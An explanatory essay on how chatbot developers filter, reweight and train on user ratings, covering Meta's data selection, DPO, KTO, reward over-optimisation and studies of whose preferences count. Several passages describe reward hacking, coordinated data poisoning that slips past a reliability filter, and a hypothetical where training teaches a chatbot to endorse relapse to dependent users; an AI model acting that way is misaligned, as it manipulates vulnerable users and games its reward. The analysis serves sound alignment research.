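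The ban would almost certainly cover thumbs-up ratings in practice, even though a click alone reveals very little. A reward model learns from the click together with the conversation that led to it, and the bill's definition of a chat log includes both the user's messages and the chatbot's replies.

The ban does not cover testing for risks of harm to users or adjusting the model to address risks the provider has identified, because the bill does not count either as training. A company could not use a fourteen-year-old's thumbs-up to make the chatbot more likeable, but if it found that the chatbot had encouraged her to starve herself, it could use that finding to correct the model. It might need a parent's permission to process the conversation at all, since the bill separately requires permission for children below an age that each legislature would set at 13 or 18.

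### Trolls, careless raters and coordinated attacks

The BlenderBot 3 demonstration shows why developers don't use every rating they are allowed to. Xu and colleagues report that crowdworkers judged 75% of the messages from ordinary participants to be of high quality, compared with 45% of those from the roughly 30% who were hostile.

The simplest filter drops everyone who behaves badly. The data that Xu and colleagues released includes a version already filtered this way. It keeps an example only if a safety classifier, a program that detects unsafe messages, never flagged anything the person wrote in the conversation, so one insult in the twentieth message also removes the nineteen polite messages before it.

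Such a filter discards useful training data. BlenderBot 3 produced inappropriate replies 0.6% of the time in ordinary conversations and as much as 2.4% in adversarial ones. If every participant received the same number of replies, the adversarial 30% would account for about 63% of the inappropriate replies, so dropping these people would remove most of the examples of what the chatbot should stop doing. Xu and colleagues wanted their model to behave well with hostile users too, and considered both kinds of conversation useful for training. They tried to learn from most conversations without adopting the judgements of people trying to trick the model.

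A safety classifier can also misclassify high-risk users as hostile. Someone who describes being abused, or who says that she wants to hurt herself, may use many of the words that trigger the classifier. Depending on how the developer trained it, a filter meant for hostile users could remove these users too, even though nobody decided to exclude them.

Xu and colleagues avoided some of these problems by judging people on how often their ratings matched a model's predictions. Looking at a person's whole record works better than looking at single ratings, because one odd rating may be a mistake, but someone who gives twenty probably does so habitually.

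An example with invented numbers illustrates how much better a developer can filter users when it has more ratings from each. Suppose that sincere users with typical tastes agree with the model's predictions on 80% of their ratings, sincere users with unusual tastes on 55%, and trolls on 30%. The developer removes anyone who agrees on fewer than 2 of 3 ratings, or on fewer than 12 of 20 if it has more data.

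| Type of user | Removed after 3 ratings | Removed after 20 ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Sincere, typical tastes | 10% | 1% |
| Sincere, unusual tastes | 43% | 59% |
| Troll | 78% | 99.5% |

With 20 ratings, the filter catches nearly every troll and removes hardly any typical users. It also removes more than half of the sincere users with unusual tastes, and collecting more ratings from them increases that share. Lowering the threshold to 8 of 20 would keep 94% of these users but let through about 23% of the trolls. The filter measures agreement, so the developer has to decide whether users who disagree are acting in bad faith or have different preferences. Few users give that many ratings, so the developer would have to judge most of them on a handful of clicks or none.

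An organised group could do more damage than ordinary trolls. Data poisoning means deliberately adding examples that teach a model something its developer doesn't want, and a feedback button gives every user a way to try it. This is easier because feedback is rare. At Meta AI's rate of one heart per thousand messages, a topic that comes up in 10,000 replies would produce about ten hearts. Ten people who agreed to reward replies recommending a certain diet pill could supply half the positive examples on that topic, even if each person were limited to one heart.

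A reliability score might not stop them either. Each could rate 17 ordinary replies honestly and misuse only three ratings. On the invented figures above, about 14 of the 20 ratings would still agree with the model's predictions, which is above the threshold of 12. To catch the group, the developer would have to look for accounts that behave alike, such as several new ones that all praise the same product in the same week. That requires records linking each rating to an account, which a privacy-minded company tries not to keep.

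### Meta's rules for choosing conversations

Developers usually still have far too much data after removing what they are not allowed to use or do not want. Nie and colleagues describe how Meta reduces the traffic from its social chatbots to a manageable set for training. They want the set to represent the target distribution of traffic while steering the model towards Meta's goals, in this project higher engagement.

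The process has three phases. First, Meta filters out conversations that fail its privacy and safety checks, using classifiers and rules that look for high-risk identifiers. Second, a small language model turns each prompt into an embedding, a list of numbers that places texts with similar meanings close together. Meta groups the prompts into clusters and prunes prompts that lie very near each other. If 50,000 people open with some version of "hi, how are you", Meta will remove most of those messages, but it is more likely to keep an unusual request.

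The third phase adjusts the mixture with stratified sampling, which divides the conversations into groups, such as languages, and draws a chosen share from each. Meta sometimes matches the shares found in its traffic and sometimes sets its own targets. The table lists the main properties that Meta controls or monitors. The last column is an inference about who gains or loses influence.

| Property | What Meta aims for | Likely effect on whose conversations count |
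|---|---|---|
| First turns | At least 10% of the samples | More weight for people who start chats and soon leave |
| Character | No more than 3% of conversations for any one character | Less weight for fans of the most popular characters |
| Region and language | Diverse and representative coverage | Can protect speakers of less common languages |
| Purpose of the prompt | A match with what users need | Depends on which needs Meta recognises |
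| Conversation length | A balance between newcomers and heavy users | Limits how far either group dominates |
| Prompt quality | Prompts that the model understands and answers well | Less weight for people whom the model understands badly |
| Prompt difficulty | A spread of difficulty, measured with a reward model | Keeps some people with complicated requests |

The 3% limit applies however popular a character is. If one character accounts for 12% of the traffic, a conversation with it has about a quarter of the usual chance of entering the set. This prevents the model from learning the habits of one character's fans as a general standard for good conversation.

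The limit does not stop one person from dominating the samples, because none of the seven properties in the table limits how much each person can contribute. A user who talks to 50 characters every day can appear in the samples for all 50, while someone who talks only to one famous character shares that character's small allotment with millions of other fans. Meta's rules favour some users over others only because those users tend to have the kinds of conversation the rules select.

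Some of the rules also serve the business directly. Nie and colleagues give "first impressions" as the reason for the minimum share of opening turns, and mention retaining "power users" in connection with conversation length. Other aims may conflict with each other. A rule that favours well-understood prompts could reduce the share of a language that the chatbot handles poorly, and the rule for regions and languages would then have to restore it.

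Meta later uses reinforcement learning, in which the model writes replies and is updated according to their scores. At this stage, Meta looks for weaknesses by preferring prompts that lead to low scores or to replies of very uneven quality. People whom the chatbot serves badly may therefore have more influence here than they had when Meta assembled the data.

Developers can also train on a user's conversation without relying on her judgement of the replies. Meta gives many of the selected conversations to trained annotators, who rank possible replies or rewrite bad ones, and the annotators' preferences provide the main reward signal. It also has candidate models write several replies to users' prompts, scores the replies with a reward model and keeps the best one if it scores highly enough. Because annotators or the reward model judge the replies, users who never click a feedback button can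 still influence the training.

A developer could discard a high-risk user's rating but keep her conversation, or discard both. Discarding only the rating prevents the model from learning directly from her approval of a harmful reply, and still lets annotators write a better one. If the developer also discards the conversation, the model trains on fewer conversations with people like her.

### Reweighting

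A developer can keep all the ratings from an overactive group but give them less weight, instead of dropping some. Suppose a quiet group makes up 90% of a chatbot's users but gives only 50% of the ratings, and a talkative group makes up the other 10% and gives the other 50%. Each rating's weight is its group's share of users divided by its group's share of ratings. The quiet group's ratings each get a weight of 0.9 ÷ 0.5 = 1.8, and the talkative group's each get 0.1 ÷ 0.5 = 0.2. During training, the developer multiplies the penalty for wrongly predicting a rating by that rating's weight, so an error on a quiet user's rating counts nine times as much as the same error on a talkative user's.

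If 40% of the quiet group's ratings and 80% of the talkative group's favour gushing replies, support is 60% in the raw data. Weighting the groups lowers it to 44% (0.9 × 40% + 0.1 × 80%), which is no longer a majority.

The price is precision. The 1,000 weighted ratings contain less information than 1,000 ratings from a balanced sample, because the result depends so heavily on half of them. Survey statisticians estimate the loss by squaring the sum of the weights and dividing by the sum of the squared weights:

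1,000² ÷ (500 × 1.8² + 500 × 0.2²) = 1,000,000 ÷ 1,640 ≈ 610

Reweighting gives the developer the equivalent of about 610 ratings. A simpler way to reach the right proportions would be to keep all 500 ratings from the quiet group and about 56 from the talkative one, but that would leave only 556. Reweighting does slightly better because it still makes some use of the talkative group's other 444 ratings.

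The loss becomes severe when the quiet group gives very few ratings. If it had given only 50 of the 1,000 ratings, each would need a weight of 18, and the effective sample would fall to about 62 ratings. A single troll's rating among those 50 would then count as much as 171 ratings from talkative users. Developers can limit the largest weights, but this undoes part of the correction.

The formula also treats every rating as independent. If ten enthusiasts gave all 500 of the quiet group's ratings, weighting would make those ten people represent 90% of the users, most of whom may share only a language or an age bracket with them. The developer also has to know which group each rater belongs to, which is easy for language, uncertain for age and very difficult for state of mind.

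Weighting can increase a group's influence only if the data includes ratings from that group. If a developer removes every rating from users under 18, the model will learn which replies to prefer from adults' ratings alone, and teenagers who use the chatbot will get those replies too.

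## How the selected feedback changes the model

After choosing whose ratings to use, a developer uses them to change the probabilities of the policy's replies. Most methods do this with a reward model's scores, while some newer ones train the policy directly on the ratings.

### From labels to scores

For preference data, developers usually rely on the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for inferring scores from paired comparisons. Let x be the context (the conversation so far), y₁ the reply that a person preferred and y₂ the one she rejected. The reward model gives each reply a score, r(x, y), and the formula turns the gap between the two scores into the probability of her choice:

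P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(z) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−z))

Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a lead of 1 gives 73% and a lead of 2 gives 88%. Training adjusts the reward model to reduce the Bradley-Terry loss, −log σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), averaged over all pairs. The loss is 0.13 if the preferred reply leads by 2 and 2.13 if it trails by 2, so training corrects confident mistakes the most.

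The probabilities depend only on the gaps between scores within a conversation. Adding 10 to every score in one conversation changes none of the probabilities, so scores from different conversations aren't comparable. This caused a problem at Meta, where Nie and colleagues found that a low average score was an unreliable sign of a difficult prompt because it often reflected other factors, such as the length of the conversation.

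Hearts and thumbs come without a rejected reply, so developers instead train a classifier to predict the probability p that a reply will get a heart. The loss is −log p if the reply got one and −log(1 − p) if it did not, which pulls p towards the share of similar replies in the training data that got hearts. Oversampling replies with hearts raises that share. In the data that Han and colleagues used, hearts were about 100 times as common as in real traffic, so the classifier would give a reply with a true chance of 0.1% a probability of about 10%, and one with a true chance of 1% a probability of about 53%. The replies stay in the same order, so the classifier can still be used to choose between them.

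### Training on the best of several replies

The simplest way to use the scores is rejection sampling, in which the developer trains the model to imitate the highest-scoring of several replies to the same prompt. Meta builds a new set of these replies for each new version of its social chatbots. Some of the candidate replies come from models with 405 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), while the deployed chatbots have 70 billion.

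Picking the best of four replies is a weak form of selection, but its effect grows quickly when repeated. Suppose the policy writes a certain kind of reply 1% of the time and the reward model always scores it highest. With four candidates, the chance that at least one is of this kind is 1 − 0.99⁴, or about 4%. If the policy learns to imitate the selected replies perfectly, it will write this kind of reply 4% of the time after one round, 15% after two, 47% after three and 92% after four.

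Meta keeps a winning reply only if it reaches a minimum score. Scores aren't comparable between conversations, so this rule probably favours the kinds of conversation in which scores tend to be high, regardless of how good the replies are.

### Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty

Reinforcement learning updates the policy continually as it writes new replies. With the KL penalty, training tries to maximise the following in each context:

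average reward − β × KL

Here π(y|x) is the policy's probability of producing reply y in context x, and π₀(y|x) is the starting model's probability of producing it. KL, short for Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average of log(π(y|x) ÷ π₀(y|x)) over the policy's replies. It is zero if the two models are identical and grows as they diverge. The developer sets β, the penalty for each unit of divergence.

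This problem has an exact solution. At the best policy, shifting a little probability from one reply to another can't improve the total, so r(x, y) − β log(π(y|x) ÷ π₀(y|x)) must be the same for every reply. Rearranging gives the formula that Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, take as their starting point:

π(y|x) = π₀(y|x) × exp(r(x, y) ÷ β) ÷ Z(x)

Z(x) is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1, so each reply's new probability is proportional to its old one times exp(r(x, y) ÷ β).

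Take a reply with a starting probability of 1% and a reward 1 point higher than that of all the others. If β is 0.2, its weight grows by a factor of exp(5), about 148, while the other replies keep a combined weight of 0.99. Its new probability is 1.48 ÷ (1.48 + 0.99), or about 60%. The result depends heavily on β:

| β | New probability of a reply that started at 1% |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7% |
| 0.5 | 6.9% |
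| 0.2 | 60% |
| 0.1 | 99.6% |

The penalty limits how far the model moves in each round of training, so changes can add up over several rounds. If a developer sets β to 1 and retrains five times, using the latest model as the new starting point each time, the reply's relative weight is multiplied by exp(1) five times. Its probability ends at 60%, the same as after one round with β at 0.2. Meta's starting point also moves, because its reference model is a running average of the initial model and later checkpoints (versions saved during training).

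The formula also exaggerates majorities, so a moderate change in whose ratings count can produce a large change in the replies everyone receives. In the earlier example of the quiet and talkative groups, 60% of the raw ratings favoured gushing replies. If those ratings were choices between a plain and a gushing reply, the Bradley-Terry model would score the gushing reply higher by log(0.6 ÷ 0.4), or 0.41. If both replies started out equally likely and β were 0.2, the trained policy would produce the gushing reply 88% of the time. Weighting the groups by their share of users lowered support for gushing replies to 44%, and the policy would then produce the gushing reply only 23% of the time.

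### Different replies for different users

Both the reward and the probabilities depend on x, which contains everything the user has said so far. If people who write in a certain way reward a certain kind of reply, the best policy gives that kind of reply to people who write that way and a different kind to everyone else.

In a hypothetical case, the starting model approves of a relapse into drinking in 1% of its replies to users who mention being tempted. One user in fifty depends heavily on the chatbot, in a way that shows in their messages. These users reward the approving reply, giving it an advantage of 1, while the other users dislike it, giving it an advantage of −1. With β at 0.2, the trained model approves of the relapse 60% of the time with the dependent users and less than once in 10,000 times with the rest.

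Across all these conversations, the rate rises only from 1% to 1.2%, so a developer monitoring the average would barely notice the change. If the messages did not indicate which users were dependent, the reward model could learn only the average reaction, which puts the reply at a disadvantage of 0.96, and the chatbot would almost stop giving that reply to anyone.

A model that is good enough to pick up the pattern in the training data can learn this difference without anyone programming it or labelling users as dependent. Williams and colleagues observed this kind of targeting in training with simulated users. The model responds to how a user writes, so someone who only sounds dependent will get the same reply as a dependent user, even if she has never rated anything.

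A user's delight at an earlier reply can confound a reward model. But if it raises the score of every possible reply equally, it does not change the policy, because normalising by Z(x) cancels the increase. A bias affects the policy only if it favours some replies over others in the same context.

### Training on labels without a reward model

Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), the method that Rafailov and colleagues introduced, uses the formula in reverse. If the best policy follows from the reward, then the reward follows from the policy:

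r(x, y) = β log(π(y|x) ÷ π₀(y|x)) + β log Z(x)

The Bradley-Terry loss subtracts one reply's reward from the other's, which cancels the term with Z(x) and leaves a loss written in terms of the policy's own probabilities. Training raises the probability of the preferred reply relative to the rejected one, with larger changes for pairs that the policy currently ranks wrongly. The developer doesn't need a reward model or new replies from the policy during training.

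DPO needs pairs, which side-by-side choices supply and thumbs do not. Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, proposed a method for single replies marked good or bad. Kahneman-Tversky Optimization takes its name from two psychologists who described how people judge gains and losses against a reference point. Let g be log(π(y|x) ÷ π₀(y|x)), which measures how much more likely the reply has become since training began. The reference point z₀ is the KL divergence between the policy and the starting model. Each rated reply then has a value:

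- for a liked reply, λ₊ × σ(β(g − z₀))
- for a disliked reply, λ₋ × σ(β(z₀ − g))

The developer chooses the weights λ₊ and λ₋, and β controls how soon further changes stop affecting the value. The loss is the reply's weight minus its value, so training makes liked replies more likely, and disliked ones less likely, relative to z₀. This reference point discourages blunt changes to the policy's general behaviour. If such a change made a liked reply more likely, z₀ would rise too and the loss would barely fall. Computing z₀ exactly would be slow, so the method estimates it by pairing prompts with replies to other prompts in the same batch.

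KTO works well on lopsided data. Ethayarajh and colleagues discarded 90% of the liked replies before training Llama-7B, a small open model, and raised λ₊, the weight on liked replies, to about 13 to compensate. The resulting model still beat one trained with DPO on the full data, with GPT-4 as the judge. They recommend setting the weights so that all the liked replies together count for 1 to 1.5 times as much as all the disliked ones. This is manageable for thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. But if a developer treated every reply without a heart as disliked, each heart would need a weight of at least 1,000 or so, and most of the "dislikes" would only mean that the user hadn't reacted. The experiments also used labels made by splitting preference pairs, and these labels are cleaner than ones based on clicks.

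In KTO, a reply has almost no further influence once its probability has moved very far in either direction. This can protect the model from mislabelled examples, such as an accidental thumbs-up. Ethayarajh and colleagues warn that the method may also ignore examples that are hard to learn but necessary. These could well include ratings from people with unusual tastes, since those ratings contradict what the policy has learned from everyone else.

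DPO and KTO also differ when users disagree. Under DPO, the policy can keep favouring the reply that a minority prefers if the starting model favoured it strongly enough. KTO, at its default weights, moves the policy towards the majority's choice, whichever reply the starting model favoured. With either method, a developer who wants to protect a small group's preferences still has to decide how much that group's ratings should count.

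### Combining several rewards

Companies rarely train on user approval alone. They usually multiply each reward by a weight and add up the results, so a large enough gain in approval can offset any loss of safety. With invented weights of 0.2 for hearts and 0.8 for safety, a reply that gains 1 point on hearts and loses 0.3 on safety changes the total by 0.2 − 0.24 = −0.04, so training discourages it. If the reply gains 2 points on hearts with the same safety loss, the total rises by 0.16 and training encourages it.

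The weights alone show little about how much each score counts, because the scores may have different scales. A classifier's probability lies between 0 and 1, while a Bradley-Terry score has no fixed range. If safety scores usually differ by 5 points between replies and heart probabilities by 0.05, then equal weights make safety count 100 times as much.

The developer can instead set a constraint, a minimum score for safety or helpfulness below which a reply gets no credit for pleasing people. Han and colleagues used a simple mix of rewards, with a smaller weight for hearts than for helpfulness. They suggest that rewarding hearts only when helpfulness is high might stop the chatbot from saying goodbye for no reason, which it had learned to do because users tend to give hearts to farewells.

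Han and colleagues applied the three rewards to separate sets of prompts. The safety model scored replies to adversarial prompts, while the heart model scored replies to ordinary users' prompts. All three tasks trained the same policy, so the safety model could still restrain replies to the ordinary prompts, but only indirectly. A conversation that is risky because the user is fragile, rather than because she asks for something forbidden, may look much more like the ordinary prompts than the adversarial ones. Han and colleagues also found that safety and hearts tended to conflict, while helpfulness and hearts mostly agreed.

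### Why higher scores eventually stop helping

A reward model learns from people's ratings of replies that earlier versions of the chatbot wrote. As training changes the chatbot's replies, the reward model has to score text unlike anything people rated. Training favours replies that the reward model overrates, so its errors don't cancel out. The result is over-optimisation, in which the score keeps rising while the quality it was meant to measure stalls or falls.

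*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives a small example. A chatbot can write three replies, with starting probabilities of 49%, 49% and 2% and true quality of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4. The reward is 60% true quality and 40% a spurious feature, such as a flattering opening. Suppose that only the third reply has this feature, with a spurious score of 1. The rewards are then 0.54, 0.36 and 0.64, so the worst reply scores highest. The reward model still looks good before training, because it ranks the two common replies correctly. Applying the formula for the best policy gives:

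| β | Share of the worst reply | Average reward | Average true quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 2% | 0.45 | 0.74 |
| 0.2 | 5% | 0.49 | 0.79 |
| 0.05 | 23% | 0.56 | 0.78 |
| 0.02 | 86% | 0.63 | 0.47 |

Light training improves the chatbot because it mostly shifts probability from the mediocre reply to the good one. Heavy training ruins it, even though the reward rises throughout training.

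Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured the same rise and fall in language models. Because human labels are expensive, they used a large "gold" reward model in place of people, trained smaller reward models on its choices, and optimised against the smaller ones. The gold score followed d(a − b × d) when they picked the best of n replies, and d(a − b × log d) in reinforcement learning, where d is the square root of the KL divergence and a and b are constants. They chose the first formula after testing up to 1,000 replies per prompt, and it still fit the results at 60,000.

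In their experiments, the KL penalty worked much like stopping training early. It did not improve the policy's gold score at a given distance from the starting model, though they caution that this result may depend on their training settings. Reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance. Beyond that, more comparisons led to higher gold scores and less over-optimisation.

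In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) develop a theory in which the achievable improvement grows roughly with √min(log M, K), where M is the number of comparisons and K is the largest KL divergence that the developer allows. Raising K above log M brings no further benefit and risks over-optimisation. Going from 1,000 comparisons to a million doubles log M, which raises the achievable improvement by only about 41%. Tests with up to 300,000 comparisons fitted this pattern well, although for the smallest reward model, log M without the square root fitted almost equally well. The tests again used a gold model in place of people, and they selected or reweighted existing replies instead of training a policy.

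Given the slow returns, a developer could plausibly discard a tenth of its ratings with little loss if that tenth resembles the rest. But the full formula counts only comparisons relevant to the prompt, and the discarded users may have supplied most of those for certain kinds of conversation. For those conversations, the reward model would have to extrapolate from what other people liked in other situations.

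*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that an overall accuracy figure can hide this weakness. A reward model that is right 90% of the time for 95% of raters and 30% of the time for the other 5% still scores 87% overall.

Reward models also go out of date. Nie and colleagues trained one on annotators' choices up to September 2024. On saved conversations, it picked the preferred reply 72.5% of the time in September's data but 57.2% of the time in October's. On conversations that annotators held live, its accuracy fell from 60.8% to 50.3%, which is about chance. Meta later released a version of the chatbot that scored unusually well with a reward model but failed to increase engagement. In an A/B test, training on prompts from conversations with the latest chatbot, rather than from older conversations, increased engagement depth, a measure of how much active users use the chatbot,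 by 10.6%.

### How the methods compare

The problem also occurs in methods that skip the reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that DPO and similar methods follow the same curve as reinforcement learning when GPT-4 judges quality. Smaller models were more likely to rely on simple features such as length.

| Method | Feedback it needs | Exposure to reward hacking |
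|---|---|---|
| Rejection sampling | Any that can train a reward model | Limited in one round, grows with the number of candidates and rounds |
| Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty | Any that can train a reward model | High if β is low, because the policy keeps finding new replies that the reward model overrates |
| DPO | Pairs of replies to the same message | No reward model to exploit, but quality still falls if training goes too far |
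| KTO | Single replies marked good or bad | Depends on the ratings, and grows if the developer repeatedly collects new ones and retrains |

The last column covers two faults. The first is that the reward model wrongly predicts what people would approve of, which more and fresher data can reduce. The second is that people approve of replies that harm or deceive them. A perfect reward model would predict that approval accurately, so training would make the chatbot better at winning it. Williams and colleagues therefore expect manipulation to emerge whichever training method a developer uses. They mostly used KTO, but preliminary experiments with a variant of expert iteration, a method that resembles rejection sampling, gave similar results.

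## How models differ when trained on different groups' preferences

With any training method, the result depends on whose ratings the developer uses. Suppose two groups compare reply A with reply B. Group 1 supplies 70% of the comparisons and prefers A 60% of the time. Group 2 supplies 30% and prefers B 90% of the time. In the pooled data, A wins 0.7 × 60% + 0.3 × 10% = 45% of the comparisons, so the model learns to favour B. If the developer drops group 2, A wins 60% and the model learns to favour A. If the model starts out equally likely to give either reply and β is 0.2, dropping group 2 raises A's share of the trained model's replies from 27% to 88%.

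The model follows group 2's preferences, even though group 2 is smaller, because nearly all of its members agree while group 1 is divided. The model would not follow them if group 2 supplied less than 20% of the comparisons.

The pooled result also holds only if the model can't tell the groups apart. If group 2's members write in a recognisable way, the model can learn to give them B and everyone else A, but only if its training data includes their ratings.

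### How the choice of raters changes which model wins

Most preference data comes without details about the raters, which makes such effects hard to study. Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024), in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, collected data that includes these details. In late 2023 they surveyed 1,500 people, born in 75 countries, about their backgrounds, their values and how they wanted an AI to behave. Of these, 1,396 then held 8,011 conversations with 21 language models. Some conversations could be about anything, while in others participants chose a controversial subject or something that mattered to them. Up to four models answered each opening message, and the participant rated every answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The conversation then continued with the highest-rated model. All the participants spoke English, and the sample leaned towards White, Western and educated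 people.

The models' rankings depended on who rated them and what the conversation was about. Mistral 7B, a small open model, ranked seven places higher among participants from Africa than it did overall, and a small Llama model ranked seven places lower among participants from Asia. Zephyr 7B did well in conversations about controversies but not in unguided ones, and Claude 2 did the reverse. I would treat any single regional shift with caution, because Kirk and colleagues found that rankings based on only 100 people were very noisy.

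Another experiment resembled a developer's choice of raters. A sample of raters picked the model they had rated highest on average, and the researchers checked how well that model suited other people. The researchers repeated this with many samples of 10 to 100 people from a group that roughly matched the US census, and with samples of 100 men, 100 White people or 100 people aged 45 and over. Small samples were more likely to pick a model that people liked less. Samples of men made worse choices for the population as a whole than representative samples of the same size did.

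The choices of White-only samples of raters appeared to satisfy the population slightly better on average than those of representative samples, but the White raters' choices left non-White people worse off. A developer that looked only at average satisfaction would therefore have preferred the White-only sample.

No model came close to pleasing everyone. Even the most popular model for the US sample had only a 45% chance of being a participant's favourite when shown with three others, compared with 25% if participants picked at random.

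### Training the same model on different groups

In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) trained models on different people's ratings, whereas participants in PRISM chose between finished models. They recruited 1,095 people in the United States and Germany to rate answers that an open model without safety filtering gave to prompts about gender. Each participant rated five answers on five qualities, including toxicity and emotional awareness, giving 27,375 ratings.

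Men rated the answers 18% less toxic than women did. Conservatives rated them 27% more emotionally aware than liberals did, and Black participants rated them 44% more emotionally aware than White participants did. These percentages come from a regression for ordered ratings, so they probably describe differences in odds rather than in points on the five-point scale.

The team then used DPO to train separate copies of seven models on equal numbers of ratings from each group. GPT-4o-mini scored the trained models' replies.

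| Ratings used for training | Quality scored | Difference in score |
|---|---|---|
| Liberals' minus conservatives' | Emotional awareness | +0.049 |
| White minus Black participants' | Emotional awareness | +0.046 |
| Women's minus men's | Toxicity | −0.035 |

Ali and colleagues describe these as differences of about 3 to 5 percentage points. All three are statistically significant, but the groups' models did not differ significantly on the quality they had not been trained on.

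Unexpectedly, models trained on ratings from groups that gave higher marks for emotional awareness scored lower on it. Lenient raters may call weak answers good, so training on their ratings may improve a model less. GPT-4o-mini's scoring may also be closer to how liberal or White raters judge emotional awareness. The experiment can't separate these explanations, because members of the groups did not judge the trained models.

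People within each group often disagreed as well. Krippendorff's alpha for toxicity ratings was between 0.33 and 0.44 within the groups, on a scale where 1 means raters agree perfectly and 0 means they agree only as much as expected by chance. A model trained on women's ratings therefore learns an average of ratings from women who often disagree.

Ali and colleagues tested the rating scale, the handling of disagreement and the training algorithm in separate experiments. All of these affected toxicity more than the difference between men's and women's ratings did:

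| Choice | Difference in toxicity score |
|---|---|
| Women's or men's ratings | 0.035 |
| Five-point or two-point scale | 0.044 |
| Keeping all ratings or taking a majority vote | 0.084 |
| DPO or GRPO | 0.139 |

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) is a form of reinforcement learning that compares several replies to the same prompt, which form the "group" in its name. The team compared GRPO with DPO in models trained for emotional awareness and low toxicity at the same time.

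Training on all the ratings reduced toxicity by 0.242 compared with no training. Averaging the ratings of each answer reduced it by 0.229, taking a majority vote by 0.158, and keeping only unanimously rated answers by 0.039. Ali and colleagues conclude that disagreement contains useful information. Keeping only unanimous answers also left much less data, since raters disagreed about roughly 85% of all answers. But a shortage of data can't explain why the majority vote did so much worse than averaging, because both leave one label per answer.

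A developer that changes its raters and its rating scale at the same time could therefore easily mistake an effect of the scale for an effect of the raters.

In *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF*, Sana, Wu and Wells (2026) kept the algorithm the same and varied the raters. They trained copies of Llama models on ratings from three groups: all 1,394 PRISM participants with usable data, PRISM's US sample, and a panel of 145 people. They drew the panel by lottery, with quotas to match American adults on seven characteristics, including age, education and religion. A fourth version used everyone's ratings but weighted them by each person's chance of being selected for the panel.

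To test the models, the team had GPT-5.2 write 3,000 questions based on 75 principles that about 1,000 Americans had helped draw up for an earlier project. GPT-5.2 also ranked the models' answers. With the largest model, the panel's version beat the version trained on everyone in 61.8% of comparisons and the US sample's version in 57.6%, although the panel supplied a tenth as many training comparisons as the full pool. The weighted version beat the unweighted one in just 52.0%.

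The panel's success seems to support choosing representative raters, but representativeness probably explains only part of it. Weighting people by their chance of selection gives the same training target as averaging over all the panels the lottery could have drawn. If demographic balance explained everything, the model trained with those weights should have done about as well as the panel's model. The team trained on only one panel, which may have been a lucky draw. Training also went through the panel's data about 20 times, compared with twice for the full data, although the models' ranking stayed the same when the team shortened the panel's training. The panel also matched Americans on demographics, but only 56 of its 145 members came from PRISM's US study.

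Fine-tuning a model for a particular population can make it less representative. *Population Fidelity* (2026) scored how well the answers of models fine-tuned towards German or Mexican culture represented surveyed populations. Across 1,440 comparisons of demographic groups, German fine-tuning improved the score in 42.5% and lowered it in 49.7%. In Germany, it improved the score in only 18 of 48 comparisons.

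Ali's and Sana's results also depend on AI judges, which may agree with some groups more than others. *AltRA-Test* (2026) compared such judges with people who had rated the safety of chatbot conversations. Four judges passed the test when compared with all the raters, but three of the four failed when compared with Latinx raters alone.

### Why pooling works like an election

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, explain what a single reward model learns from people who disagree. They use "hidden context" to mean anything that affects a rating but is missing from the reward model's input, such as who the rater is, what instructions she followed, or even the day of the week.

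They prove that a reward model trained with the Bradley-Terry loss ranks replies by their Borda count, a rule from voting theory. The proof assumes unlimited data and randomly chosen pairs. With n possible replies, the Borda count of reply a is:

BC(a) = (1 ÷ n) × the sum, over every reply b, of P(a preferred to b)

A reply's score is the average probability that it wins a comparison. With only two replies, the one that wins most comparisons ranks first, regardless of how strongly people feel about the choice.

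Siththaranjan and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that helps students apply to college. Its developer asks users whether they want to see information about the Pell Grant, which helps low-income students in the United States pay for college. Suppose that 80% of users come from richer families and find the information slightly annoying, so that its value is −1 to each of them and 10 to each of the other users. Its average value is 0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 1 = 1.2, so the chatbot should mention the grant if the aim is to do the most good on average. But users prefer the mention in only 20% of comparisons, so the model learns to leave it out. The poorer students lose however much the money matters to them because the majority is united, unlike in the earlier example, where Group 2 won because the majority was divided.

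Comparisons don't record how much people care, so a better reward model would not solve this. If the information were worth only 2 to the poorer students, its average value would be −0.4, yet everyone would make the same choices. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover the ranking by average value from comparisons alone. A slider like PRISM's partly records how much people care, although two people may mean different things by the same score.

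With three or more replies, the Borda count can also override a majority. Suppose 60% of users rank three replies in the order A, B, C, and 40% rank them B, C, A. Reply A beats each of the other replies 60% of the time. Reply B beats A only 40% of the time but always beats C, so it wins 70% of its comparisons on average. The reward model therefore scores B highest, even though most users prefer A to B. If the developer had left out reply C, A would have scored highest.

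This gives raters a reason to lie. If the 60% who like A best pretended to prefer C to B, reply B would win only 40% of its comparisons and A would rank first.

*Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) examines how far pooling people's preferences can reduce average satisfaction in the worst case. It uses the ratio of the highest average satisfaction a model could achieve to that achieved by the trained model. Without a KL penalty, the worst-case ratio for DPO and standard reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is at least about twice that of Nash Learning from Human Feedback, a method for finding a policy that no other policy can beat in head-to-head comparisons. With a KL penalty, the ratio for DPO and RLHF can be far larger or unlimited, depending on which pairs people compare. Typical losses may be much smaller. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*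 (2026) lists a reply whose title describes RLHF as "a decent utilitarian aligner".

### Separate and distributional reward models

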